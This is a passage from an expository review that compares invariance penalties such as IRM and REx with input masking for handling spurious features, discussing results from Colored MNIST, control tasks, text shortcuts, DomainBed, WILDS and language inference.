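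The evidence from real images is weaker. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent between the paper's low-diversity and high-diversity settings, while ERM's rose from 76 to 89 per cent. On Waterbirds, IRM's rose from 74 to 86 per cent and ERM's from 68 to 84 per cent. ERM therefore improved more than IRM on both datasets, and the high-diversity setting also removed most of the spurious correlation. On coloured digits, IRM's worst-group accuracy was seven points higher than ERM's even at zero diversity, where there are no differences between environments for IRM to use, so some other effect of the penalty was probably responsible.

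Before training, a designer can do a rough check by measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. If no feature's correlation varies much, the paper recommends collecting data from more diverse environments instead of more data from similar ones.

### Spurious features without an input of their own

With enough suitable environments, a penalty can find spurious features that no choice of inputs could remove. Arjovsky and colleagues tested this with 20 inputs, half of them causes of the target and half effects. In some versions they rotated the data so that every observed input mixed causes and effects, and deleting any one input would have discarded part of the causes. Using only three environments, one of them to choose $\lambda$, IRM estimated the weights on causes and effects more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight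 versions of the experiment.

Wang and colleagues also object to selecting features in advance, because the spurious part is often spread over several interacting features. The earlier sensor, which reads $X = C + kZ$ plus noise, where $Z$ is the nuisance, is a small example. An engineer needed to know $k$ to correct the reading, but IRM can in principle learn the correction from data.

To see how, write any linear rule on $X$ and $Z$ as $p(X - kZ) + rZ$. Let $C$ have variance 1 and the sensor noise variance 0.1, as before. If $\rho_e$ is the covariance of $C$ and $Z$ in environment $e$, and $v_e$ is the variance of $Z$, the scalar condition is

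$$1.1p^2 - p + r(2p - 1)\rho_e + r^2 v_e = 0.$$

If $\rho_e$ and $v_e$ vary independently across three environments, $r$ must be 0. The only remaining rules are the all-zero rule and $p = 0.91$, which is the rule the engineer would have obtained by correcting the reading and has the same error of 0.091.

If $v_e$ is always 1 and only the correlation varies, there is another solution, with $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.47$. At an average correlation of 0.9, its training error is 0.073, so IRM would select it over the correct rule. If $Z$ and $C$ become independent, its error rises to 0.5, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. The designer doesn't need to know $k$ but does need environments in which both the spread of $Z$ and its correlation with $C$ vary.

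## Experiments with a planted spurious feature

The proofs about input removal and invariance penalties rest on assumptions that researchers can seldom check on real data. Experimenters can avoid this problem by taking a task with a known solution, planting a spurious feature that predicts the answer in training, and reversing or scrambling that feature for the test. They then know the best achievable score, and any reliance on the planted feature lowers the test score. Removal is also trivial because the experimenter can leave out the planted feature, which favours removal in the comparison.

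### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the best-known experiment of this kind, to test IRM. It is based on MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9).

The experimenters first gave every low digit the label 0 and every high digit the label 1. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time. Finally they coloured each image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swapped the colour with a probability of 20 per cent in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment. Red images therefore usually showed high digits in training and low digits in the test.

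The label noise is essential because without it shape would predict the label perfectly, and ordinary training would gain little from using colour. The noise lowers shape's accuracy to 75 per cent in the pooled training data, where colour is right 85 per cent of the time. The table gives average accuracies, in per cent, over ten runs with small neural networks.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
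|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Training on grey images, which removes the spurious feature from the input, beat IRM by about six points. Results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in the test environment, compared with 2.5 for IRM.

The drop in accuracy from training to test indicates how much each model used colour. A rule that always follows colour loses 75 points, from 85 to 10 per cent, and a rule that never uses it loses nothing. ERM lost 70 points and IRM 3.9, about a twentieth of the maximum. By a rough calculation, IRM's remaining use of colour explains about half of its shortfall against the grey model. The other half would come from recognising the digits less well, so the penalty probably suppressed some useful information too.

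IRM's result also depended on a well-chosen penalty weight. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, which reuses the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues to compare several penalties, warns that results in its comparison came from tuning on the test set, which a designer would not have. In tests with the DomainBed benchmark suite, where settings were chosen using only the training environments, IRM no longer outperformed ERM.

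The same paper tests how much IRM's success depends on the two training environments being alike in everything except colour. In three variants, the environments also differ in their mix of low and high digits, in the particular digits that appear, or in which of two shades of red and green they use. REx, which penalises the variance of the errors across environments, did better than IRM in all three. To rule out unlucky settings, the experiments covered 340 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the penalty weight and learning rate) at each level of imbalance. When the environments differed strongly, no combination got IRM above chance, while REx beat chance in only 4.4, 23.7 and 2.0 per cent of trials in the three variants. REx is less suitable when the target is noisier in some environments than in others, because the errors should then differ. IRM did better in simulations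 of that case.

### The cart-pole study and its guarantee

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues add eight extra signals to the inputs of a cart-pole controller. They compare ordinary PPO on all twelve inputs with PPO on the four core ones, for a standard pole, a pole twice as long and a pole three times as heavy. They score each policy by its average return.

| Pole | Inputs | Signals informative | Signals replaced by noise |
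|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 core | 500 | 500 |
| Standard | All 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Long | 4 core | 487 | 487 |
| Long | All 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Heavy | 4 core | 346 | 347 |
| Heavy | All 12 | 490 | 14 |

The paper concludes that removal, unlike soft regularisation, guarantees that the policy depends only on variables with a causal influence on the task. The mask does ensure that the policy ignores the eight signals, but the assurance that the other four inputs are causal comes from the experimenters, who chose the list by hand.

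The near-zero gap between the last two columns also follows from the design, because the signals affect neither the masked policy nor the pole. Small differences, such as 346 against 347, are sampling noise. The masked policy's returns are therefore informative, but the gap is not.

On the heavy pole, the masked policy earned only 346, while the policy with all twelve inputs earned 490 when the signals held. The four readings describe the physical state completely, so the masked policy probably earned less because it had not learned the task well. The signals may have made the heavy pole easier to learn. Of these two policies, the masked one would earn a higher average return on the heavy pole only if the signals failed in more than about 30 per cent of episodes. On the standard pole, the masked policy did better whether or not the signals held.

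The larger gap in the evidence is that da Costa Cunha and colleagues ran no penalised baseline. Their results show that removal works better than doing nothing, but not how it compares with the soft regularisation that the claim is about. They could have tested an invariance penalty, because the signal differed across their four training domains. A finite penalty would probably have left some reliance on the signals, but a controller that gives them a little weight might still keep the pole up. Only an experiment could show how much the remaining reliance would reduce the return.

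### An input that helps without being a cause

Study C in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In one of its three tasks, a policy must choose a dose for a patient whose sensitivity $U$, between 0 and 1, is hidden. The right dose is $1 - U$. The policy learns from records of past decisions and receives a noisy measurement $Z$ of the sensitivity as input. $Z$ has no effect on the outcome and is useful only because it is correlated with $U$, so a mask that kept only the causes of reward would remove it.

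Policies that received $Z$ earned an average reward of 0.71 over the three tasks, about 65 per cent more than the 0.43 earned by policies that did not. The paper calls policies that receive $Z$ "causal" because conditioning on $Z$ adjusts for the hidden variable. This use of the word is reasonable, but it differs from that in the cart-pole study, where "causal" meant that a policy received only causal inputs.

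The two results are compatible because the cart-pole test breaks the link between the extra inputs and the right action, while Study C leaves the link between $Z$ and $U$ intact. Suppose $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the paper. On average, a policy that gives the dose $1 - Z$ is off by 0.08, and one that always gives 0.5 is off by 0.25. If the instrument broke and $Z$ became unrelated to $U$, the first policy would be off by about 0.34 on average.

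Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated a case in which such a link does change, much like the earlier example with one stable and one unstable input. They trained on 10,000 records and tested in many unseen environments. Regret stayed below a fixed level for the policy that used only the stable input, but the worst-case regret of the policy that used both inputs had no such limit.

### Penalties in control tasks

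Zhang and colleagues came closest to the comparison missing from the cart-pole study, using a harder task in which the controller must first swing the pole up. They added inputs equal to the true state multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. They also added a little noise to the true readings, so the multiplied copies were less noisy. One method they tried was an IRM penalty on the network that predicts reward. Their own method learns a representation of the state from which a single model can predict what happens next in every environment, and it penalises any information in the representation about which environment it came from. This method had a much smaller gap between training and test than either IRM or ordinary training on the pooled data.

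In another experiment, on a simulated running robot whose background colour varied, they found IRM "very brittle to tune in practice". The variance penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* beat both IRM and ordinary training on two simulated control tasks with added spurious features. Its settings were chosen on a third task, which makes the result more convincing than if they had been tuned on the test tasks. So a poor result for IRM in control does not apply to every invariance penalty.

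Zhang and colleagues also compared removal with ordinary training in a small linear problem with three state variables, one of them irrelevant to predicting the others. They applied invariant causal prediction to data from three environments to identify the irrelevant variable, then dropped it. The resulting predictor had no generalisation error when they set that variable to new values. The predictor fitted on all three variables gave the irrelevant one a small weight, so its error grew without limit as that variable's values became more extreme.

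Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, carried the idea of IRM over to policies more directly. They look for a representation on which a single policy is the best possible in every training domain at once. Their algorithm has no penalty weight. It gives each of the $n$ domains its own policy $\pi^d$ and acts with the average,

$$\pi^{\text{av}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \pi^d.$$

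The algorithm updates one domain's $\pi^d$ at a time to raise the reward that the average policy earns in that domain. It reaches an equilibrium when no change to a single $\pi^d$ would raise the average policy's reward in the corresponding domain. Under some technical conditions, these equilibria are exactly the invariant policies. If the average policy relied on a feature in a way that suited only one domain, changing another domain's $\pi^d$ to counteract that reliance could raise the reward in that other domain. In practice, the algorithm only approximates an equilibrium.

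Their first test is a linear control problem with a state $s$ of 20 numbers. The controller receives

$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_d \end{bmatrix} s,$$

where $W_c$ is the same in every domain and passes on the whole state, and $W_d$ produces 1,000 distractor readings by a formula that changes from domain to domain. Within any one domain the distractors are as informative as the core readings, so training has no reason to ignore them. The table gives the cost of control in a new domain, where lower is better.

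| Training domains | Gradient descent | Gradient descent, two-layer policy | Invariant policy optimisation | Optimal policy on the state alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 32.1 |

The last column shows the cost that could be achieved by removing the distractors. Sonar and colleagues note that gradient descent finds the optimal policy in a single domain if the controller sees only the state, so a designer who could mask the distractors would need only one domain to reach a cost of 32.1. With ten domains, the invariant method's cost was 35 per cent higher than that, but it was far better than ordinary training and required no information about which readings were distractors. Its lead depended on having many distractors. With 100 distractors and five domains, the two-layer policy had a cost of 36.3, compared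 with 42.5 for the invariant method and 38.5 for a version of it that also learned a representation.

In the second test, a robot in a small grid must fetch a key to open a door. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. PPO and the invariant method both earned an average reward of 0.94 in training. With grey keys, PPO fell to 0.80 and the invariant method to 0.85. This difference is smaller than PPO's standard deviation of 0.12 across ten runs, but the invariant method was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The grid supplies colour as a separate set of numbers, so masking it would have been easy, but the reported comparison doesn't include a policy with colour masked.

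In the third test, a simulated robot arm learned to open doors with almost no hinge friction and was then tested on much stiffer ones. At the highest friction, the invariant method opened 81.0 per cent of doors and PPO 78.2 per cent, with standard deviations of about 13 points across five runs. In three of its five runs, PPO learned to push with the outside of the arm's hook, which works on a loose door but is less reliable on a stiff one. The invariant method learned to hook the handle in all five. The test has no spurious input that a designer could remove, because the problem lies in the choice of movement.

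### Shortcuts planted in text

The most detailed recent test in classification is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether IRM's success depends on how the spurious link arises, using three types of shortcut planted in three text datasets. The tasks are to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance.

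In the first type, the label produced the shortcut. The experimenters inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The word matched the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and never in the test. In the second type, a hidden variable influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word, and the word's link to that variable changed between environments. In the third, the experimenters chose which texts to include, rather than inserting words, so that the label became associated with the text's length or, for book reviews, with the reviewer's star rating.

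DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. The experimenters kept it fixed and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. The test accuracies with the shortcut reversed, in per cent, were as follows.

| Source of the shortcut | Method | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label | ERM | 11.7 | 41.7 | 14.7 |
| The label | IRM | 67.2 | 79.8 | 72.8 |
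| A hidden common cause | ERM | 50.1 | 24.4 | 62.2 |
| A hidden common cause | IRM | 63.8 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | ERM | 54.4 | 75.6 | 20.9 |
| Selection of texts | IRM | 72.1 | 83.6 | 70.1 |

IRM did better by 7 to 58 points in all nine cases when the shortcut no longer held, and worse by 2 to 12 points in all nine when it still held. Its advantage disappeared when the two training environments were identical and tended to grow as they became more different, as the theory predicts.

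These figures probably overstate how well IRM works, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose its penalty weight, 100, by comparing accuracies on data with the shortcut reversed. The results for a hidden common cause are also in doubt. In an appendix on the search over penalty weights, ERM beats every version of IRM on this type of shortcut, in all twelve combinations of dataset and label noise. On the news articles with 20 per cent label noise, for example, ERM scores 81.4 per cent in the appendix and the best version of IRM scores 78.3 per cent, but ERM scores 24.4 per cent in the main results. The text accompanying the appendix nevertheless describes IRM as consistently ahead. I would rely on the results for the other two types of shortcut and treat this one as unsettled.

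In the same search, how IRM compared with ERM depended heavily on label noise. With the inserted words and no noise, ERM reached 80.7 per cent accuracy on the news articles and IRM, at the chosen weight, reached 73.3 per cent. The topic was then easy enough to read from the text that ERM relied less on the shortcut, and the penalty lowered accuracy overall. On film genres, raising the noise from zero to 25 per cent cut ERM's accuracy from 51.6 to 7.5 per cent, while IRM's rose slightly from 68.5 to 73.8 per cent.

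The study has no baseline that removes the spurious feature from the input. Removal would be trivial for the inserted words, because deleting them restores the original text, but hard for the shortcuts created by selection, because a reviewer's satisfaction shows throughout the wording of a review.

Gender in biographies poses the same problem, and the experimenters tested it with pairs of professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. They resampled real biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other and never in the test. Gender was not an input, but names and pronouns revealed it. Average test accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43 per cent with ERM to 79 per cent with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text gave ERM fewer other cues. For attorneys and paralegals, however,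 IRM reached only 47 per cent, which is below chance.

### What happens as the penalty grows

The last experiment in the text study shows that a penalty can overcorrect. The experimenters replaced actors' names in 5 per cent of film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. In the test, they compared unaltered reviews with reviews that named either the matching or the misleading actor.

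ERM classified 87.0 per cent of reviews correctly with the matching actor's name and 57.4 per cent with the misleading one. At a penalty weight of 100, IRM's accuracies were 72.6 and 67.1 per cent, so it was much less sensitive to the name. But its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 71.6 per cent, against ERM's 75.9. It also reversed the planted association for positive reviews, where inserting Adam Sandler's name raised accuracy by 5 points. A weight of 75 reduced the effect on positive reviews almost to zero but left a 12-point loss in accuracy on negative ones. No single weight removed the effect for both classes, perhaps because the pretrained model already associated the two names with different things.

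Wang and colleagues varied the strength of many penalties, including IRM's, on data with separate stable and planted features. Under IRM, the model's reliance on the planted feature did not fall steadily as the penalty grew, so even if strengthening the penalty helps, a designer can't assume that strengthening it further will help more.

The penalties began to damage the stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because chance differences between small samples make a stable feature look unstable.

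The experimenters also built a case in which judging inputs one at a time fails. Two features each varied with the environment, but their variations cancelled when combined, so the combination was a stable predictor. Penalising each feature separately destroyed the combination along with the shortcut, and a mask that deleted each unstable input would also have lost it. A penalty that accounted for how the two features varied together kept the combination and suppressed the shortcut, but it used the true sensitivities, which the experimenters knew because they had made the data. The standard penalties, which did not use the true sensitivities, did not consistently keep the combination while suppressing the shortcut.

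### One mask, used in two ways

Most of these experiments use knowledge of the spurious feature to design the mask but not the penalty. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) compares the two more fairly by using the same information for both.

The robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. It has to learn a reward function, a formula that scores how well a movement meets the user's wishes, from demonstrations and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 numbers, only some of which matter for a given instruction. In simulation, the experimenters wrote the preferences themselves, so they knew which numbers mattered.

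A mask $m$ marks each component $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). One method sets the irrelevant components to zero. The other keeps them and adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\bigr|,$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to component $j$. The penalty discourages the reward from changing when an irrelevant component changes. This is functional invariance, pursued by training instead of wiring, and it needs no environments.

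With correct masks, both methods beat a model that received the instruction but no mask. When a large language model, GPT-4o, produced the masks from the instruction, zeroing did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalised model still beat the one without a mask. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when a mask is wrong, zeroing deletes components that matter. A penalised model can still use such a component if the demonstrations provide enough evidence for it.

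This explanation is plausible but not fully tested. In a separate check on six simple preferences with clear instructions, the language model kept every relevant component, and its mistakes were keeping irrelevant ones. With vaguer instructions, it dropped some relevant components. The explanation requires that wrong deletions caused harm in the main comparison, which used more complex preferences, but the paper does not report the same breakdown for those.

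The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, and the penalised model again predicted preferences best. They also report that its reward changed less than the zeroing model's when they added noise to irrelevant components. If a mask is correct and stays in place during the test, noise in the inputs it deletes cannot affect the reward, so the difference must come from faulty masks or from how the experimenters applied them.

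Other researchers try to learn the mask from the data. *TransMASK* (2026) describes a method for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. It multiplies the state by a learned matrix, constrained so that giving one feature more weight leaves less for the others. In its experiments, most of the weight went to the relevant features. But if a spurious feature predicts the expert's action better than the core features do, as colour did for the digits, this constraint would seem to shift weight from the core features to the spurious one.

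*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out that a network that computes a new mask for each image may generalise poorly. In an unfamiliar scene, it can hide the wrong pixels before the policy receives the image. Unlike a fixed mask, a computed mask also doesn't guarantee that the removed pixels have no influence on the action, because those pixels can still affect the mask.

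## Image, text and preference classifiers with natural spurious features

The pasture behind a cow is not a separate input, so removing it requires first identifying which pixels belong to the cow and which to the background. Writing style is harder to isolate because the words that convey the style also convey the content, and an answer's length is a property of the whole text. Removal therefore needs a tool that locates the feature, such as a program that outlines the animal, and it can fail wherever that tool fails. An invariance penalty needs no such tool, but the large benchmarks of 2020 and 2021 gave little support to the idea that penalties do best on natural features.

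### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test suite for methods that train a model on several domains (their word for environments) and then apply it to a new one. It contains seven image datasets. In PACS, for example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of objects and then have to recognise the same kinds of objects in sketches. In Terra Incognita, the domains are wildlife cameras at four locations, each with its own background.

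Earlier papers used different networks and tuning budgets, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave fourteen methods the same network and the same number of random settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unseen domain, with settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains.

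| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 |

About four fifths of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet. None of the other thirteen methods beat ERM by more than one point on average, and no improvement was statistically significant. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any of these methods did.

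The scores are weaker evidence against penalties than they may appear. Many of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, so a score similar to ERM's may only mean that the search settled on a small weight. In the 2020 version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. If sketches differ from photographs only in style, there may be no unstable link for IRM to penalise, and the network struggles only because it was not trained on sketches.

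### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

Colored MNIST does contain a spurious link that varies between domains, and its average accuracy of about 52 per cent combines very different results. DomainBed's version has three domains, in which colour agrees with the label 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time, and each serves in turn as the test domain. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when the test domain is the 10 per cent one, where the link is reversed.

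| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| On held-out images from the training domains | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| By leaving out one training domain at a time | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| On images from the test domain | 28.7 | 58.5 |

A rule that follows colour alone would score 10 per cent, so IRM in the first row relied on colour as fully as ERM did. This happened because the selection procedure uses validation accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, where colour is also the better predictor. Any setting that makes the penalty work lowers that accuracy by about ten points, so the search discards it.

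Leaving out one training domain hardly helps, because the penalty works by comparing domains and only one remains for training. The figure of 23.1 has a standard error of 10.7, which would result from two repeats at 10 per cent and a third at 49. If so, even the best repeat was no more accurate than guessing.

The procedure in the last row shows that the search included settings with which IRM largely worked, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

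When the test domain was one of the other two, ERM scored about 72 per cent with no penalty, because its training data then included the reversed domain. With the 80 and 10 per cent domains pooled, colour agrees with the label 45 per cent of the time and is nearly useless, so ERM learns shape.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a related experiment with a fourth domain. When colour in the extra domain agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time, the methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. When the extra domain was also mostly reversed, the gap nearly closed. A designer who can collect data in which the spurious correlation is reversed may therefore not need a penalty.

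### WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new countries and new wildlife cameras. It included only datasets on which the shift made ordinary models perform much worse. It chose settings on a validation set from further domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. This tests a penalty more fairly than DomainBed's main procedure, because the validation set also differs in domain from the training data.

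They ran IRM on nine of the ten datasets. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Genetic treatments in new batches of cell images | Accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Properties of new kinds of molecule | Average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy in the worst group | 56.0 | 66.3 |
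| Land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Wealth in new countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Product ratings by new reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Code completion in new projects | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 64.3 |

Macro F1 is the average across all species of a score that combines missed animals with false alarms. IRM beat ERM only on toxic comments, and the paper attributes that gain to the implementation, which showed the model more examples from small groups. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, did better still, at 70.0 per cent. Some of the results in which IRM did worse than ERM are also uncertain. On the tumour task, the standard deviations between runs were 6.4 points for ERM and 8.1 for IRM.

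The wildlife camera data is most like the example of the cow on its pasture, because each camera has one fixed background. ERM's score fell from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones, where IRM scored half as high as ERM. The paper does not isolate the cause, but chance differences between cameras may have made useful features look unstable, as in the small samples with planted features.

### Reassessments from 2023 to 2026

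Later work has not reversed these results for IRM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared methods on three of DomainBed's datasets with the pretrained part of the network frozen, so that any differences would come from the training objective alone. IRM and ERM both scored 62.2 per cent on PACS, and they scored 74.5 and 74.3 on VLCS and 56.1 and 56.5 on OfficeHome, respectively. The paper's own method beat the baselines by two to just over four points on average, so the datasets left some room for improvement.

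*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the DomainBed benchmark with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation, and the WILDS benchmark with showing that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still have large performance gaps under natural shifts.

High scores on these benchmarks may now reflect what a model saw in pretraining more than how it treats spurious features. DomainBed starts from a network pretrained on a large collection of images, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that this pretraining may leak information about the domain held out for testing. The problem grows with the size of the pretraining data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in the standard benchmarks are poorly separated. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, already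 classifies these datasets accurately without training on them, possibly because its pretraining data included similar images.

A different weakness of worst-environment scores is that a single mistake can determine them when an environment has few examples. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that a few test locations in the WILDS camera data contain only a handful of images, so instead of using worst-location accuracy, it averages over locations with at least 50 images.

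### Removing a background

Neither DomainBed nor WILDS includes a baseline model with masked backgrounds, so the two benchmarks cannot show whether removal would have done better than IRM. DomainBed does test a softer form of removal by randomly cropping and flipping training images, shifting their colours and turning one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such changes "feature removal", because a model trained on images of the same animal in many colours depends less on colour.

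On Terra Incognita, these changes raised ERM's accuracy from 41.5 to 46.1 per cent with the larger network and from 35.0 to 40.0 per cent with the smaller one. Both gains are larger than IRM's 1.5-point lead over ERM there. With the larger network, accuracy on VLCS and OfficeHome fell by about a point. Random changes help only if they happen to disrupt the misleading feature and spare the useful ones. Unlike a mask, they still allow the misleading feature to affect the output.

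A mask closes that path more directly. A segmentation program marks the pixels that belong to the animal, and everything else becomes a uniform grey. If $x$ is the image and $m(x)$ is the mask, with 1 for animal pixels and 0 for the rest, the classifier computes

$$f\bigl(m(x) \odot x\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because the program computes the mask from the whole image, the background can still influence the mask, and the classifier can see the mask's outline.

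Suppose that 90 per cent of cows stand on grass and 90 per cent of camels on sand, and that the segmentation program used to mask the background leaves a ragged fringe around the animal in 95 per cent of pictures with grass but only 5 per cent of those with sand. The fringe then appears around 86 per cent of cows and 14 per cent of camels. A classifier that uses only the fringe is right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one that uses the grass itself. If cows and camels swap backgrounds, the fringe classifier's accuracy falls to 14 per cent. Masking has removed the visible grass outside the animal's outline, but a classifier can still use the fringe to infer the background.

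Better segmentation does not always solve this. A swimming duck's legs are under water, so even a perfect mask of the visible bird has a flat lower edge, while the mask of a bird on a branch includes its feet. The outline alone therefore shows whether the bird is on water, and if most of the water birds in training are swimming, it also predicts the class.

A designer can look for such leaks by filling every mask with one flat colour and training a classifier on the silhouettes. Accuracy above chance means the outlines carry information about the label. Some of that information is legitimate, such as a camel's hump, so the designer should also test the silhouette classifier on images with unusual backgrounds. If its accuracy falls sharply on those images, the outlines were carrying information about the background.

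Replacing the background with one from a random image, instead of with grey, makes the new pixels uninformative but leaves the animal's outline visible. Keeping a rectangular box around the animal hides the outline but retains some of the original background, and the box's size and position can still be informative.

Masking can also take place inside the network, by discarding the internal features at background positions. Masking in a late layer removes less background information. Each convolutional layer combines a pixel with its neighbours, so after many layers a feature located on the cow may also describe the grass around it. In a transformer, the attention layers can mix distant parts of the image from the start. Discarding the features at grass positions afterwards doesn't undo the mixing. To exclude the background information, the network must apply the mask before any mixing, or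 keep animal and background positions separate in every layer. Even then, the network can detect the animal's outline from which positions are missing.

### Word patterns in language inference

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tests IRM on a task where the shortcut is part of the sentence. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictory hypotheses often use negation, so a model can guess "contradiction" from a word like "didn't" without reading the premise. Deleting the hypothesis would make the task impossible, and deleting the negation would change the right answer.

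The experiments begin with a toy dataset of one-letter sentences, where an added letter is the shortcut. When the shortcut reversed, IRM was 100 per cent accurate and ERM was zero per cent accurate. The experimenters then put a marker before the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset of real sentence pairs. The marker matched the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. They also trained a model on the same sentences without markers, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between a penalty and removing the shortcut from the training data.

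| Test markers that match the label | Trained without markers | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 90.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| 33 per cent | 89.3 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| None | 88.9 | 79.2 | 83.5 |

When no marker matched, ERM was only slightly less accurate than the model trained without markers, and IRM recovered a little under half of that gap. A model can get about 90 per cent right from the sentences alone, against 80 per cent from the marker, so ordinary training already favoured using the sentences. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, label noise had made the shortcut more predictive than the digit's shape.

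For the natural shortcut, the experimenters first trained a model on the hypotheses alone. They used its predictions to sort the sentence pairs by whether the shortcut helps, misleads or is uninformative, then mixed these groups to form two environments. IRM raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 62.6 to 65.1 per cent, but lowered it on the helpful pairs from 97.4 to 91.4 per cent and on the uninformative pairs from 84.5 to 82.6 per cent. Among the helpful and misleading pairs, IRM would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 70 per cent were misleading.

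Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since human annotators also agreed less often on the misleading pairs. A second shortcut was the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share. For this shortcut, IRM's gain on misleading pairs was 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs.

The gains did not carry over to test sets that other researchers had built to expose shortcuts. IRM did no better than ERM on one and did worse than ERM on HANS, which targets word overlap. Dranker and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in these sets differ from those that varied between the study's environments. Designers who use IRM this way must know the shortcut well enough to sort the data by it, so the penalty loses much of its advantage over removal.

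IRM did best when the shortcut was strong, most examples contained it and there was plenty of data. With less data, some runs scored close to chance even on the training set. These failures resemble the all-zero rule from the theory, but a designer can detect them without test data.

### A penalty that settled on comment length

Adragna, Creager and colleagues, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used IRM to classify online comments as toxic or not. They sampled the comments so that mention of an identity, such as being Muslim, coincided with toxicity in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test.

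Adragna and colleagues found that IRM did better than ERM for three of the four identities they tried. For comments about Black people, test accuracy was 58.1 per cent with IRM and 48.2 per cent with ERM. The exception was neurodiversity, where IRM scored 62.5 per cent and ERM 63.0. They estimate that a model that ignored identity entirely could reach about 80 per cent.

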